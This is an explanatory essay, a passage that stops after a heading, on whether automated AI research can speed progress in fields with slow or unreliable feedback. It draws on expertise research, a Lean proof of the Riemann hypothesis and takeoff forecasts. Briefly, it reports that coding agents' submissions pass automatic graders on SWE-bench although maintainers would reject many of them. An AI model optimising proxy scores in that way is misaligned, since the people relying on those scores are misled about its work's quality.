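# Can Automated AI Research Speed Up Progress in Fields Without Fast, Reliable Feedback?

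## What does it mean for a field to lack fast, reliable feedback?

Feedback is information about how good an action or judgment was. Programmers get it within seconds when they run tests, but doctors may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, if they ever do. AI systems have improved fastest where feedback is fast and reliable, especially in mathematics and code, and AI companies now use those systems to help develop the next generation of AI. Researchers disagree about whether this could also bring rapid progress in strategy, management, medicine and long-range forecasting, where good feedback is scarce.

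Two cases mark the ends of the range from fast, reliable feedback to slow, unreliable feedback. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and a second, independently written program did so in just under 28 minutes. The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities,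 2026).

Suppose the board of a supermarket chain voted to enter a neighbouring country. The costs would be clear within a year. It might take seven years to see whether the decision was wise, and by then the exchange rate would have moved, a competitor would have entered or left the market, and most of the people who voted would have left the board. Nobody could rerun those years with a different decision, so two competent analysts could study the same accounts and still disagree about whether it was right.

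*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI development. No one can definitely test a decision like the board's vote. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, will they also become good at such decisions, and how soon?

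### Five properties of feedback

Research on human experts shows that skill grows where people have prompt feedback and valid cues, which are things they can observe when making a judgment and that are reliably linked to the outcome. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a field "kind" if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" if it is absent or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) gives Hogarth's examples of weather forecasting as a kind field and emergency-room medicine as a wicked one. But a field can be kind in one respect and wicked in another, because feedback varies in at least five ways.

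*Delay* is the time from an action to its result. It limits how many times a learner can act, see what happened and try something different. A three-minute delay allows 480 rounds a day, while a five-year delay allows two in a decade, even if a thousand copies of the learner run in parallel. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this the problem of serial experimentation, in which even top experts in many fields have to see how one experiment turned out before they can design the next.

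*Noise* is the part of a result that has nothing to do with the quality of the work. For example, a patient can die despite a sound treatment plan, or a reckless investment can make a fortune. Formal proof has very little noise, but the programs that check proofs can have bugs. Breitner, who wrote the faster of the two checkers above, describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) a spike in bugs found in Lean's own checker and its alternatives during 2026. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers for this reason.

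The quantity of feedback also matters, because noise does less harm when there are many results. Someone whose yes-or-no judgments are right 60% of the time is better than a coin-flipper, who would be right 50% of the time. But detecting that difference takes about 194 judgments with known results, at the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting real skill). A weather forecaster who makes one judgment a day would reach that number in under seven months, while an executive who makes five big decisions a year would need almost four decades.

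*Cost* includes both money and harm to the people affected by mistakes. In one automated project at Anthropic, nine AI agents worked for five days on an AI training problem with a numerical score, and the computing and model fees came to roughly $18,000. A drug trial costs far more and exposes patients to risk. A government could not justify starting a war to test its theory of deterrence.

Feedback also varies in *fit*, or how well what people measure matches what they want. When they can't observe the result they want, they use a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, they might use a benchmark score to judge usefulness, or this year's share price to judge the soundness of a ten-year plan. If the proxy is bad, people quickly learn the wrong thing from fast, noiseless feedback. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that human maintainers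 would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used coding test. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Even the Riemann proof needed a separate check that it proved the right statement, since a flawless proof of a slightly different one would have been worthless. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to compare the theorem that Alpöge's code proves with the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and the statements matched. These checks address only whether the hypothesis is true. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that they do not explain the proof, and an explanation is a good part of what mathematicians want.

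AI researchers have a similar list. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* starts from puzzles such as sudoku, which are far easier to check than to solve. Verifier's law is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, as NOTA6 (2026) summarises it in Chinese in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*. Wei's conditions for easy verification are an objective right answer, a check that takes seconds, the capacity to check many candidates at once, low noise, and a graded score for ranking candidates. Wei uses "low noise" to mean that the check tracks real quality, so it covers most of what fit means here. Wei does not list cost separately.

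The graded score is a useful addition because it depends on the learner as well as the task. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a small test in which twelve models, released over about three years, tried to reproduce a 2018 experiment in AI safety. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded pass or fail, but scores on a list of 14 separate requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so bad that a check could not have distinguished between them, and the task would have looked impossible to verify. The test covered only one task, with three attempts per model, and somebody already knew what a correct answer looked like. Still, it suggests that a task sometimes seems uncheckable because the attempts are poor. A graded score does not shorten delays, however, such as the wait for the supermarket's seventh year.

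### Six fields compared

A checkable task is one whose result a person or program can score quickly, cheaply and correctly. In a hard-to-check field, feedback on the quality of work is late, noisy, rare, or dependent on disputed judgment. The table rates six fields as good, middling or poor on each property. These ratings are rough judgments, and a specialist in any of the fields could reasonably change one or two.

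| Field | Delay | Noise | Quantity | Cost | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Good: minutes to hours | Good: almost none | Good: limited only by computing | Good: computing time | Good for truth, poor for insight |
| Software | Good: seconds to hours | Good, if the tests are sound | Good: very many runs | Good: computing time | Middling: working code may be unfit to merge |
| AI research | Middling: hours for small experiments, months for large training runs | Middling: small gains can be chance | Middling: many small experiments, few large ones | Middling: cheap when small, very expensive when large | Middling: scores may not carry over to scale or real use |
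| Medical diagnosis | Middling: days for a laboratory result, years or never for some outcomes | Middling: patients vary | Middling: many patients, fewer confirmed diagnoses | Middling: extra tests and follow-up | Middling: records may repeat the first doctor's error |
| Drug development | Poor: years | Middling: large trials average out chance | Poor: few drugs reach large trials | Poor: high, with risk to patients | Middling: good for survival, weak for laboratory proxies |
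| Geopolitical strategy | Poor: years to decades | Poor: luck and other states' choices | Poor: few comparable cases | Poor: errors can cost lives | Poor: people dispute what success was |

Feedback varies widely within a single row of the table. A dermatologist who sends a mole to the laboratory has an answer in days, while an emergency physician who sends a patient home often hears nothing more. Even in mathematics, the time depends on how strict a check people want. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the strictest run on a much shorter version of the proof took five hours with six checkers, which is still far less than a drug trial takes. AI research sits in the middle of the table because its small experiments resemble software and its largest questions resemble strategy.

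### Training, automated AI research and takeoff

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns text into predictions about what comes next. Training starts with an enormous body of human writing. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), and the training program adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually follows slightly more likely. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the next stage, fine-tuning on human feedback, which turns a model that imitates internet text into something like a helpful assistant. For mathematics and code, developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model makes many attempts and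 an automatic check rewards the successful ones.

Text prediction gives instant, cheap and nearly unlimited feedback, but its weakness is fit. For example, the model learns what a person would probably write about entering a foreign market, but the text does not always record whether the entry succeeded.

Automated AI research means AI systems developing better AI with little or no human labour. Toner and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for any use of AI that speeds up this work, and reserve "full automation" for AI systems driving the entire process. They divide the work roughly between research engineers, who write code, run experiments and fix what breaks, and research scientists, who choose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide where to use scarce computing power. Much of the scientists' skill is called research taste.

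Companies have made some progress towards automating AI research. Chen (2026) reported in September that OpenAI says it has created an automated research intern and hopes to follow it with an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (*OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human guidance, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days (龙, *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*). High-level planning, such as deciding what to work on, still made up a small share of what OpenAI's agents produced. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that AI research will be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

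Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. According to Forethought, each further improvement is harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the automated researchers improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

Takeoff speed has two common meanings. The classic one is the time from artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level ability in every area) to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds that definition imprecise and prefers to measure effects in the world. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work. The two measures can differ because a system could excel at every test available in a data centre and still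 produce only slow progress in a slow field.

### The argument for a stall

Some forecasts leave little room for slow fields. The AI 2027 scenario, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, recall, went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a single year. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The argument against expecting superintelligence in every field soon afterwards goes like this:

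1. Skill at a task needs valid cues and feedback.
2. Many important fields supply little of either.
3. Automating AI research does not create what is missing.
4. So progress in those fields will lag, and takeoff will be slower or more uneven than forecasts assume.

Reed makes a closely related argument, while warning readers that the claims are "bombastic". Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models need to practise. In Reed's view, neither better sample efficiency (how much a learner improves per example) nor simulation will make up for the missing data, so superintelligence in most fields other than coding has to wait until companies have put AI to work throughout the economy.

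The first evidence on premise 1 comes from studies of people, which can compare professions and test whether veterans judge better than novices or a simple formula. Those results apply to machines only if the obstacle to learning is missing information rather than the limits of human memory or attention. Testing the premise therefore also requires checking directly whether models learn from records that human experts fail to learn from.

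Premise 2 depends partly on how many past decisions have known outcomes, and how well anything visible at the time predicted them. A field that gives each practitioner little feedback may still have decades of archived outcomes. The premise also depends on how well substitutes for feedback work. One is a reward model, which learns to predict expert judgments and can score work that can't be checked automatically. Another is a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer. Researchers can run experiments to compare such scores with real outcomes, where those have been recorded.

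Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe found it self-evident that an AI highly capable at AI research would do well at many other things. Others expected each new field to need a costly effort to gather data and adapt the system. Who is right depends largely on whether feedback in a field is scarce or absent. If it is scarce, automated researchers might invent methods that learn more from each result, or find cheaper ways to run experiments. Reed replies that if it is absent, even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency won't help, because there is no feedback to learn from. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that train models on checkable tasks and test them on other tasks, from measurements of sample efficiency, and from comparisons between systems that have practised in a field and systems that have only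 read about it. Whether AI research is itself checkable also matters, because poor feedback on research taste would slow self-improvement.

The conclusion covers two outcomes, "slower" and "more uneven" progress. "Slower" means that the whole process takes longer. Progress could also be "more uneven" if AI became superhuman at mathematics and programming in 2027 but stayed ordinary at corporate strategy for years after. Comparing rates of progress across fields can show unevenness directly, but estimating the effect on dates requires a model of takeoff. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a model that separates "transfer", the share of a small experiment's gain that survives at full scale, from "validity", how well the measured gain tracks real value. Changing only how fast AI judgment about validity improves in this model gives an estimate of how far slow feedback would move the forecast.

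## Which professions develop genuine expertise?

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein came from rival traditions but found that they mostly agreed about expert intuition. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The work has to offer valid cues, and the professional has to have had an adequate chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. By intuition they meant a judgment that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning.

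### Firefighters, chess players and nurses

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong. His doubts about intuition went back to the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army using field tests and an interview. He felt he knew each candidate and could tell how they would do in combat. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

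In the 1980s, Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. Most commanders considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander would recognise the fire as similar to earlier ones, think of a suitable plan, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work. If the plan had a flaw, the commander adjusted it, and considered another plan only if there was no easy fix. The commanders were drawing on more than ten years of experience with real and imagined fires.

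Klein's tradition grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot showed that grandmasters quickly pick out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often don't even consider them. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces on sight. Learning that many takes about a decade, or 10,000 hours, of serious play.

Chess ratings measure skill unusually well because they depend on wins and losses against other rated players. Firefighting has no comparable measure, and researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their peers, who might say that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition use a harder test, comparing the expert's predictions with the best that a statistical model can make from the same information. A clinician could beat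 every novice and still fail this test, which Klein's fire commanders never took. So part of the contrast between impressive firefighters and unimpressive psychologists may come from how researchers measured them.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit are a more convincing case, because a blood test could show whether they were right. They could detect that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents in detail and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Interviews with nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers used them to build a training programme for new staff.

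Kahneman and Klein explain all these cases with Simon's idea that skilled intuition is recognition. Something in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. The first condition is therefore that the situation contains something to recognise, though this need not make the outcome certain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but they can still learn which bets reliably improve their chances. The price of a single share offers no such pattern to learn, because if public information showed that the share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed the price up.

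The second condition can fail even where the first holds. Burning buildings give signs that they may collapse, and experienced fire commanders know them. But few commanders have fought a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel, so most have had no chance to learn the signs there.

Kahneman and Klein also say that people with enough talent will eventually become skilled in an environment that offers valid cues and good feedback. One of their own examples doesn't fit this claim well. Baseball scouts and managers had ample opportunity to learn how to judge players, yet they often overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to a player's appearance. Their feedback may have been worse than it looked, since a scout rarely finds out how well a rejected player would have done. It's also possible that a profession can keep teaching its members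 bad habits for decades even when better information is readily available.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

People without skill still have intuitions, and these feel much the same as skilled ones. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but a quick check shows that the total would then be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got the puzzle wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective universities.

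Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality. Suppose a manager reads three glowing references for a job applicant, all based on the same former boss's opinion. The manager will probably feel surer than after reading one, despite having learned nothing more. Kahneman named his own experience with the officer candidates the "illusion of validity".

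One way to test confidence is to ask for probabilities and compare them with what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In research from the 1970s and 1980s, American weather forecasters' probabilities came close to how often it rained, whereas physicians who examined patients for pneumonia gave probabilities far above the share who turned out to have it. Weather forecasters have an advantage because they always find out the next day whether it rained. But some of the physicians' error may have been caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. A doctor who rounds up for this reason might still be good at telling which patients are more likely to be ill.

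Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse to give judgments outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein connect this with their fields' standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. If they are right, an expert's confidence is most informative in fields with good feedback, where people least need to rely on it.

### Skill in one part of a job

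A single profession can contain both kinds of judgment. Auditors may be good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe a company, but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a firm will succeed commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced, which depends on what everyone else already expects. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule in professional life.

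Differences in feedback within a job explain much of why professionals are expert at some parts of it and not others. A psychotherapist sees straight away whether a remark has upset a patient, but may never hear how that patient was doing five years later. The immediate feedback can then do some harm, because the therapist's justified confidence about the session also makes them overconfident about the patient's distant future.

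Skill may not transfer even between tasks with the same logical structure. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) found that experts performed much worse when a task they were good at was replaced by a logically equivalent one in an unfamiliar setting. The researchers concluded that the experts had learned rules of thumb suited to the original setting and had little grasp of the underlying concepts. This fits the idea of expertise as recognition, because people who have learned to respond to certain cues have nothing to guide them when those cues are missing.

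### Shanteau's comparison of professions

Kahneman and Klein took much of their evidence about professions from the psychologist James Shanteau. In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau noticed that researchers who doubted experts had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while researchers who admired experts had mostly studied fields whose subject matter stays constant, such as physics. He argued that competence depends on knowledge of the field, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and the nature of the task. He thought researchers had paid too little attention to the task.

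In the studies he reviewed, experienced people performed well as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. They performed poorly as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Shanteau then set out the features that seemed to separate good performance from bad:

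| Feature of the task | Where experts do well | Where experts do badly |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert judges | Things | Human behaviour |
| Does it change? | It stays the same | It changes |
| Agreement among experts | They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree |
| Predictability | Higher | Lower |
| Attitude to errors | People expect some | People expect few |
| Repetition | Similar cases recur | Each case is unique |
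| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Method of analysis | Objective methods exist | Subjective judgment only |
| Structure | The problem divides into parts | It doesn't |
| Decision aids | Common | Rare |

The features in this table tend to occur together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of feedback. A grain inspector and a psychiatrist, for example, differ on nearly every row. Some features are clearly not essential, since test pilots are on the good list even though they deal with situations that change by the second. Others may be as much results of expertise as causes of it, because a profession can develop decision aids and objective methods only after somebody has worked out how to do the job well.

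People also weren't assigned to these professions at random, and clear feedback affects who stays in a profession as well as what they learn. A weak chess player soon learns this by losing and probably takes up something else, while a weak therapist may practise for forty years without the therapist or anyone else noticing. Veterans in fields with clear feedback would therefore look better than veterans elsewhere even if neither group had learned anything from practice.

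Researchers have nevertheless kept the general approach. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) again uses task features to explain why skill differs between professions. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists, but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. Shanteau himself came to think that whole professions were too broad a unit. In *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010), he and Dalgleish argued that researchers should assess experts on the specific tasks their field requires.

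### Do experience and practice make professionals better?

If feedback is what turns experience into skill, long experience should help much less where feedback is poor. Testing this requires a measure of skill that doesn't depend on seniority, which researchers have often lacked. Shanteau defined experts as people their own profession recognises as highly skilled. Harwell and Southwick list four common misconceptions about expertise research, including the belief that reputation or experience can identify expert performers.

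There is little evidence from research that doctors and psychotherapists keep improving with years in practice. Doctors with longer careers score worse on measures of care quality more often than they score better, and patients of veteran therapists do about as well as patients of newer ones. These results don't prove that experience is useless, because older doctors trained when standards were different and the most experienced therapists may get the most difficult patients.

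Even musicians, who can hear every mistake, can stop improving. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, describe a comparison of expert pianists in which the older group played no better than the younger group, despite having practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours compared with 17,927. Most of the older pianists' later practice maintained pieces and skills they already had. They were also between 52 and 68 years old, so the extra practice may have been counteracting the effects of age.

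Anders Ericsson had argued since 1993 that the kind of practice matters. He and two colleagues studied violinists at a music academy and found that the best had done more than 10,000 hours of deliberate practice by age 20, compared with about 7,800 for the good violinists and about 4,600 for the least accomplished group. In the strict sense, deliberate practice requires a teacher who sets individual exercises, a goal that the student can picture, immediate feedback on each attempt, and the chance to try again. Ericsson later used the term "naive practice" for simply doing a job every day.

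*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies of 11,135 people to estimate how much deliberate practice matters in general. The studies reported 157 correlations between hours of practice and performance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that practice statistically explains. That share was 12% overall and ranged from 26% in games to under 1% in the professions. A later correction (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018, *Corrigendum*) changed the figures to 14% overall and 1% for professions, as reported in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020).

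The figure for professions provides almost no evidence about whether practice is wasted where feedback is poor. It came from seven correlations and 321 people, and the professions were computer programming, military flying, football refereeing and selling insurance. Programmers and pilots get some of the fastest feedback of any profession, and the sample included no doctors, managers or strategists. The original correlation was 0.05, but it was so uncertain that the true share of variation in performance explained by practice could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. Ericsson and Harwell also point out that most of the referees' practice hours were not aimed at making more accurate decisions.

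Ericsson objected more broadly that Macnamara had counted far too many activities as deliberate practice, including lectures, team training and watching sport on television. He and Harwell kept only studies with a sound measure of superior performance, practice directed at that performance, and hours spent either alone or under individual supervision. The 14 remaining correlations averaged 0.54, meaning practice accounted for 29% of the variation in performance.

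| Field | Macnamara, original | After the correction | Ericsson and Harwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 25% (5 correlations) |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 50% (3) |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 34% (5) |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 10% (1) |
| Professions | Under 1% | 1% | None qualified |
| All fields | 12% | 14% | 29% (14) |

Ericsson and Harwell then raised 29% to 61% by allowing for errors of measurement. People can't remember exactly how much they practised twenty years ago, and performance varies from day to day, so the observed correlation is weaker than the true one. The standard correction divides the explained share by the reliability of each measure, where 1 would mean a perfect measure. They assumed 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

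$$\frac{0.54^2}{0.6 \times 0.8} \approx 0.61$$

Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at around 0.8, which would lower the figure to 46%. They also object that he once dismissed 87 of their 88 studies, including several he had previously cited in his own support. Their argument is stronger on this point, because nobody can test a theory whose definition of practice keeps changing. But both sides agree that practice matters in games, music and sport, and Ericsson and Harwell found no usable data on professions.

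These percentages describe differences between people, not whether practice improves a given person. If every violinist in an orchestra had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, though none of them could have joined without it. In an early experiment of Ericsson's, one student went from memorising 7 digits to memorising 79 after more than 200 hours of training. In a study of chess players that Hambrick and colleagues describe, the time taken to become a master ranged from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000.

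Macnamara's comparison of predictable and unpredictable activities is more relevant to Kahneman and Klein's first condition. The researchers rated how far the situation could change while a person was acting. People who did not know the results also rated the activities, and their close agreement with the researchers rules out the possibility that activities were called unpredictable simply because practice did not help. In the original analysis, practice explained 24% of the variation in performance for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. The ratings don't test the second condition, however, since a pilot in an emergency usually learns within minutes whether an action worked.

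### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can also be fast and frequent but misleading. Early in the twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, and his faith in the method grew each time a patient he expected to fall ill did. But he was giving them typhoid himself, because he didn't wash his hands between patients.

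Hogarth used this story when he introduced the idea of wicked environments. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives a later version, which compares the situation where people learn with the situation where they use what they have learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

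Their running example is a manager who hires people based on a test. Suppose 100 people apply, the manager hires the 50 with the highest scores and gives them excellent mentors, and 40 of them do well. This 80% success rate doesn't prove that the test works, though it seems to, because the manager never sees how the other 50 would have done with the same mentors. If they would have done just as well, the test is worthless and the mentors deserve the credit.

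The manager's evidence has two separate faults. It leaves out the low scorers, and the manager's treatment of the high scorers has changed their results. There is a third fault if the applicants change without the manager's knowledge, for instance because the local university has lowered its admission standards. Then even an accurate lesson from past years no longer applies.

More experience doesn't fix any of these problems. In a noisy but kind environment, people can learn by seeing enough cases, because random noise averages out. But the manager could hire 10,000 people in the same way and remain just as wrong, as would anyone else who learned from those records. To find out whether the test works, the company would have to hire some low scorers and give them the same mentors. Few companies would want to hire people they expect to fail.

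People also cut off their own feedback. A manager who tries a new process, gets a bad result and drops it will never learn whether the result was bad luck. Hogarth and colleagues call this the "hot stove" effect. Bad first impressions tend to last because people avoid the experiences that might correct them. Investors who study only funds that are still trading and journalists who study only successful companies make a related mistake by leaving out the failures.

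Hogarth and Soyer have shown that better experience can improve judgment. They gave participants probability problems that people usually get wrong and let them watch a simulation produce one outcome after another. The participants then answered quite accurately. This is firmer evidence than a comparison of grain inspectors with psychiatrists, because the experimenters controlled what people experienced. But they could build the simulation only because they already knew the correct probabilities, and nobody knows those for most business decisions.

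### Why experts failed at long-range political forecasts

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts in a field with very slow feedback. He collected long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events from highly educated, experienced specialists. Kahneman and Klein report that, fifteen years after he began, the specialists had proved no more accurate about long-term political events than untrained newspaper readers.

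Kahneman and Klein attribute poor political forecasts to the task itself, arguing that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to predict. They imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, and nobody could have known in advance which version would happen. They conclude that long-term political forecasting, like picking shares, offers practically no valid cues.

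There is an independent reason to think share prices are unpredictable, since traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted them. The argument that politics is unpredictable relies mainly on experts' failure to forecast it, which has another possible explanation. Someone who makes ten-year forecasts waits ten years for the first results and sees perhaps three rounds of them in a career, which is too few to learn from even if some cues do predict the outcome. If researchers treat every failure by experts as proof that a field is unpredictable, they can't test whether unpredictability explains the failures.

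The thought experiment shows only that some large events depend on accidents. Other things change slowly and visibly. For example, everyone who will be 70 in 2060 was already alive in 2026, so much about pension costs in 2060 is predictable now. Many political questions probably lie between those extremes. Tetlock also compared specialists with newspaper readers, so his results showed that specialist knowledge added little, not that nobody could do better. Later forecasting tournaments identified people who consistently beat their peers, mostly on questions that would be resolved within about a year.

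The two explanations differ on whether studying more past conflicts would help. If nothing visible today is connected with how a conflict will end in thirty years, no amount of study will teach a forecaster to predict it. But if there are signs that take thirty years to check, a single career is too short to learn them, while two centuries of archives might be enough.

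## Do the limits on human experts apply to machines?

Experts may judge badly because their field has no valid cues, or because they haven't learned the cues that exist or don't use them well. Where there are no valid cues, a machine with the same information has the same problem. But people fail to learn or use cues partly because of how they learn and remember, so a machine might avoid those failures.

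A 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, is a clear case of the second problem. Hillel Einhorn had expert doctors examine biopsies from 193 patients, score several features of each, and then rate the overall severity of the disease. All the patients eventually died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The overall ratings predicted almost nothing about survival, but the scores for the separate features did predict it once a statistical formula combined them. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, considers this typical of experts, who in his view know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find.

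### The lens model equation

Psychologists measure the two problems separately with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s. Take a loan officer who predicts the profits of small firms from five financial ratios. A statistician can find the weighted sum of the five ratios that best predicts the firms' actual profits. The statistician can also find the weighted sum that best predicts the officer's judgments, which shows how much the officer relies on each ratio. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two:

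$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Every symbol is a correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship:

- $r_a$ is achievement, the correlation between the officer's judgments and the real outcomes.
- $R_e$ is predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- $R_s$ is consistency, the correlation between the officer's judgments and the weighted sum that best imitates them. It drops if the officer gives the same firm a different rating on a different day.
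- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the officer gives the cues the right relative weights.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the officer picks up something real that both sums miss.

Suppose $C$ is zero, so the second half of the equation disappears. If the cues allow a correlation of at most 0.5 with the outcome, a judge with matching of 0.8 and consistency of 0.7 achieves 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. A machine that applied the judge's weights with perfect consistency would achieve 0.40. If it also learned the right weights, it would reach 0.5, and more reasoning about the same cues could not raise the correlation further.

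$R_e$ isn't a firm ceiling, and a low value doesn't prove that a field is unpredictable, because it covers only a weighted sum of the cues that researchers measured. An officer might know that heavy debt is dangerous mainly for firms with a single big customer, which no weighted sum can express. In the example above, a $C$ of 0.5 would raise the judge's achievement from 0.28 to 0.59, well above the supposed maximum. Karelaia and Hogarth found much lower real values, averaging 0.05 overall and 0.17 in studies of experts. But modern machine learning is good at finding combinations of cues like the officer's, and better instruments can add new cues.

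Karelaia and Hogarth gathered results from 259 sets of tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. Predictability, matching and consistency each averaged about 0.8, and achievement averaged 0.55. Replacing each judge with the weighted sum that imitates them would have raised average achievement to 0.64. Matching averaged 0.88 when people had two or three cues, but 0.71 when they had more. That looks like a limit of human attention, and it matters outside the laboratory because every field study in the collection had more than three cues.

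Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that feedback is not all experts lack. In most of the experiments, people made a series of judgments, about 100 on average, and they generally improved. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each case made them improve more, but telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did help. Most of these experiments were short and artificial, so outcomes may still teach people a lot over a career. But people seem to learn surprisingly little from a noisy series of results, while a statistician could use the same results to calculate how much weight to give each cue.

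### Simple formulas against trained judges

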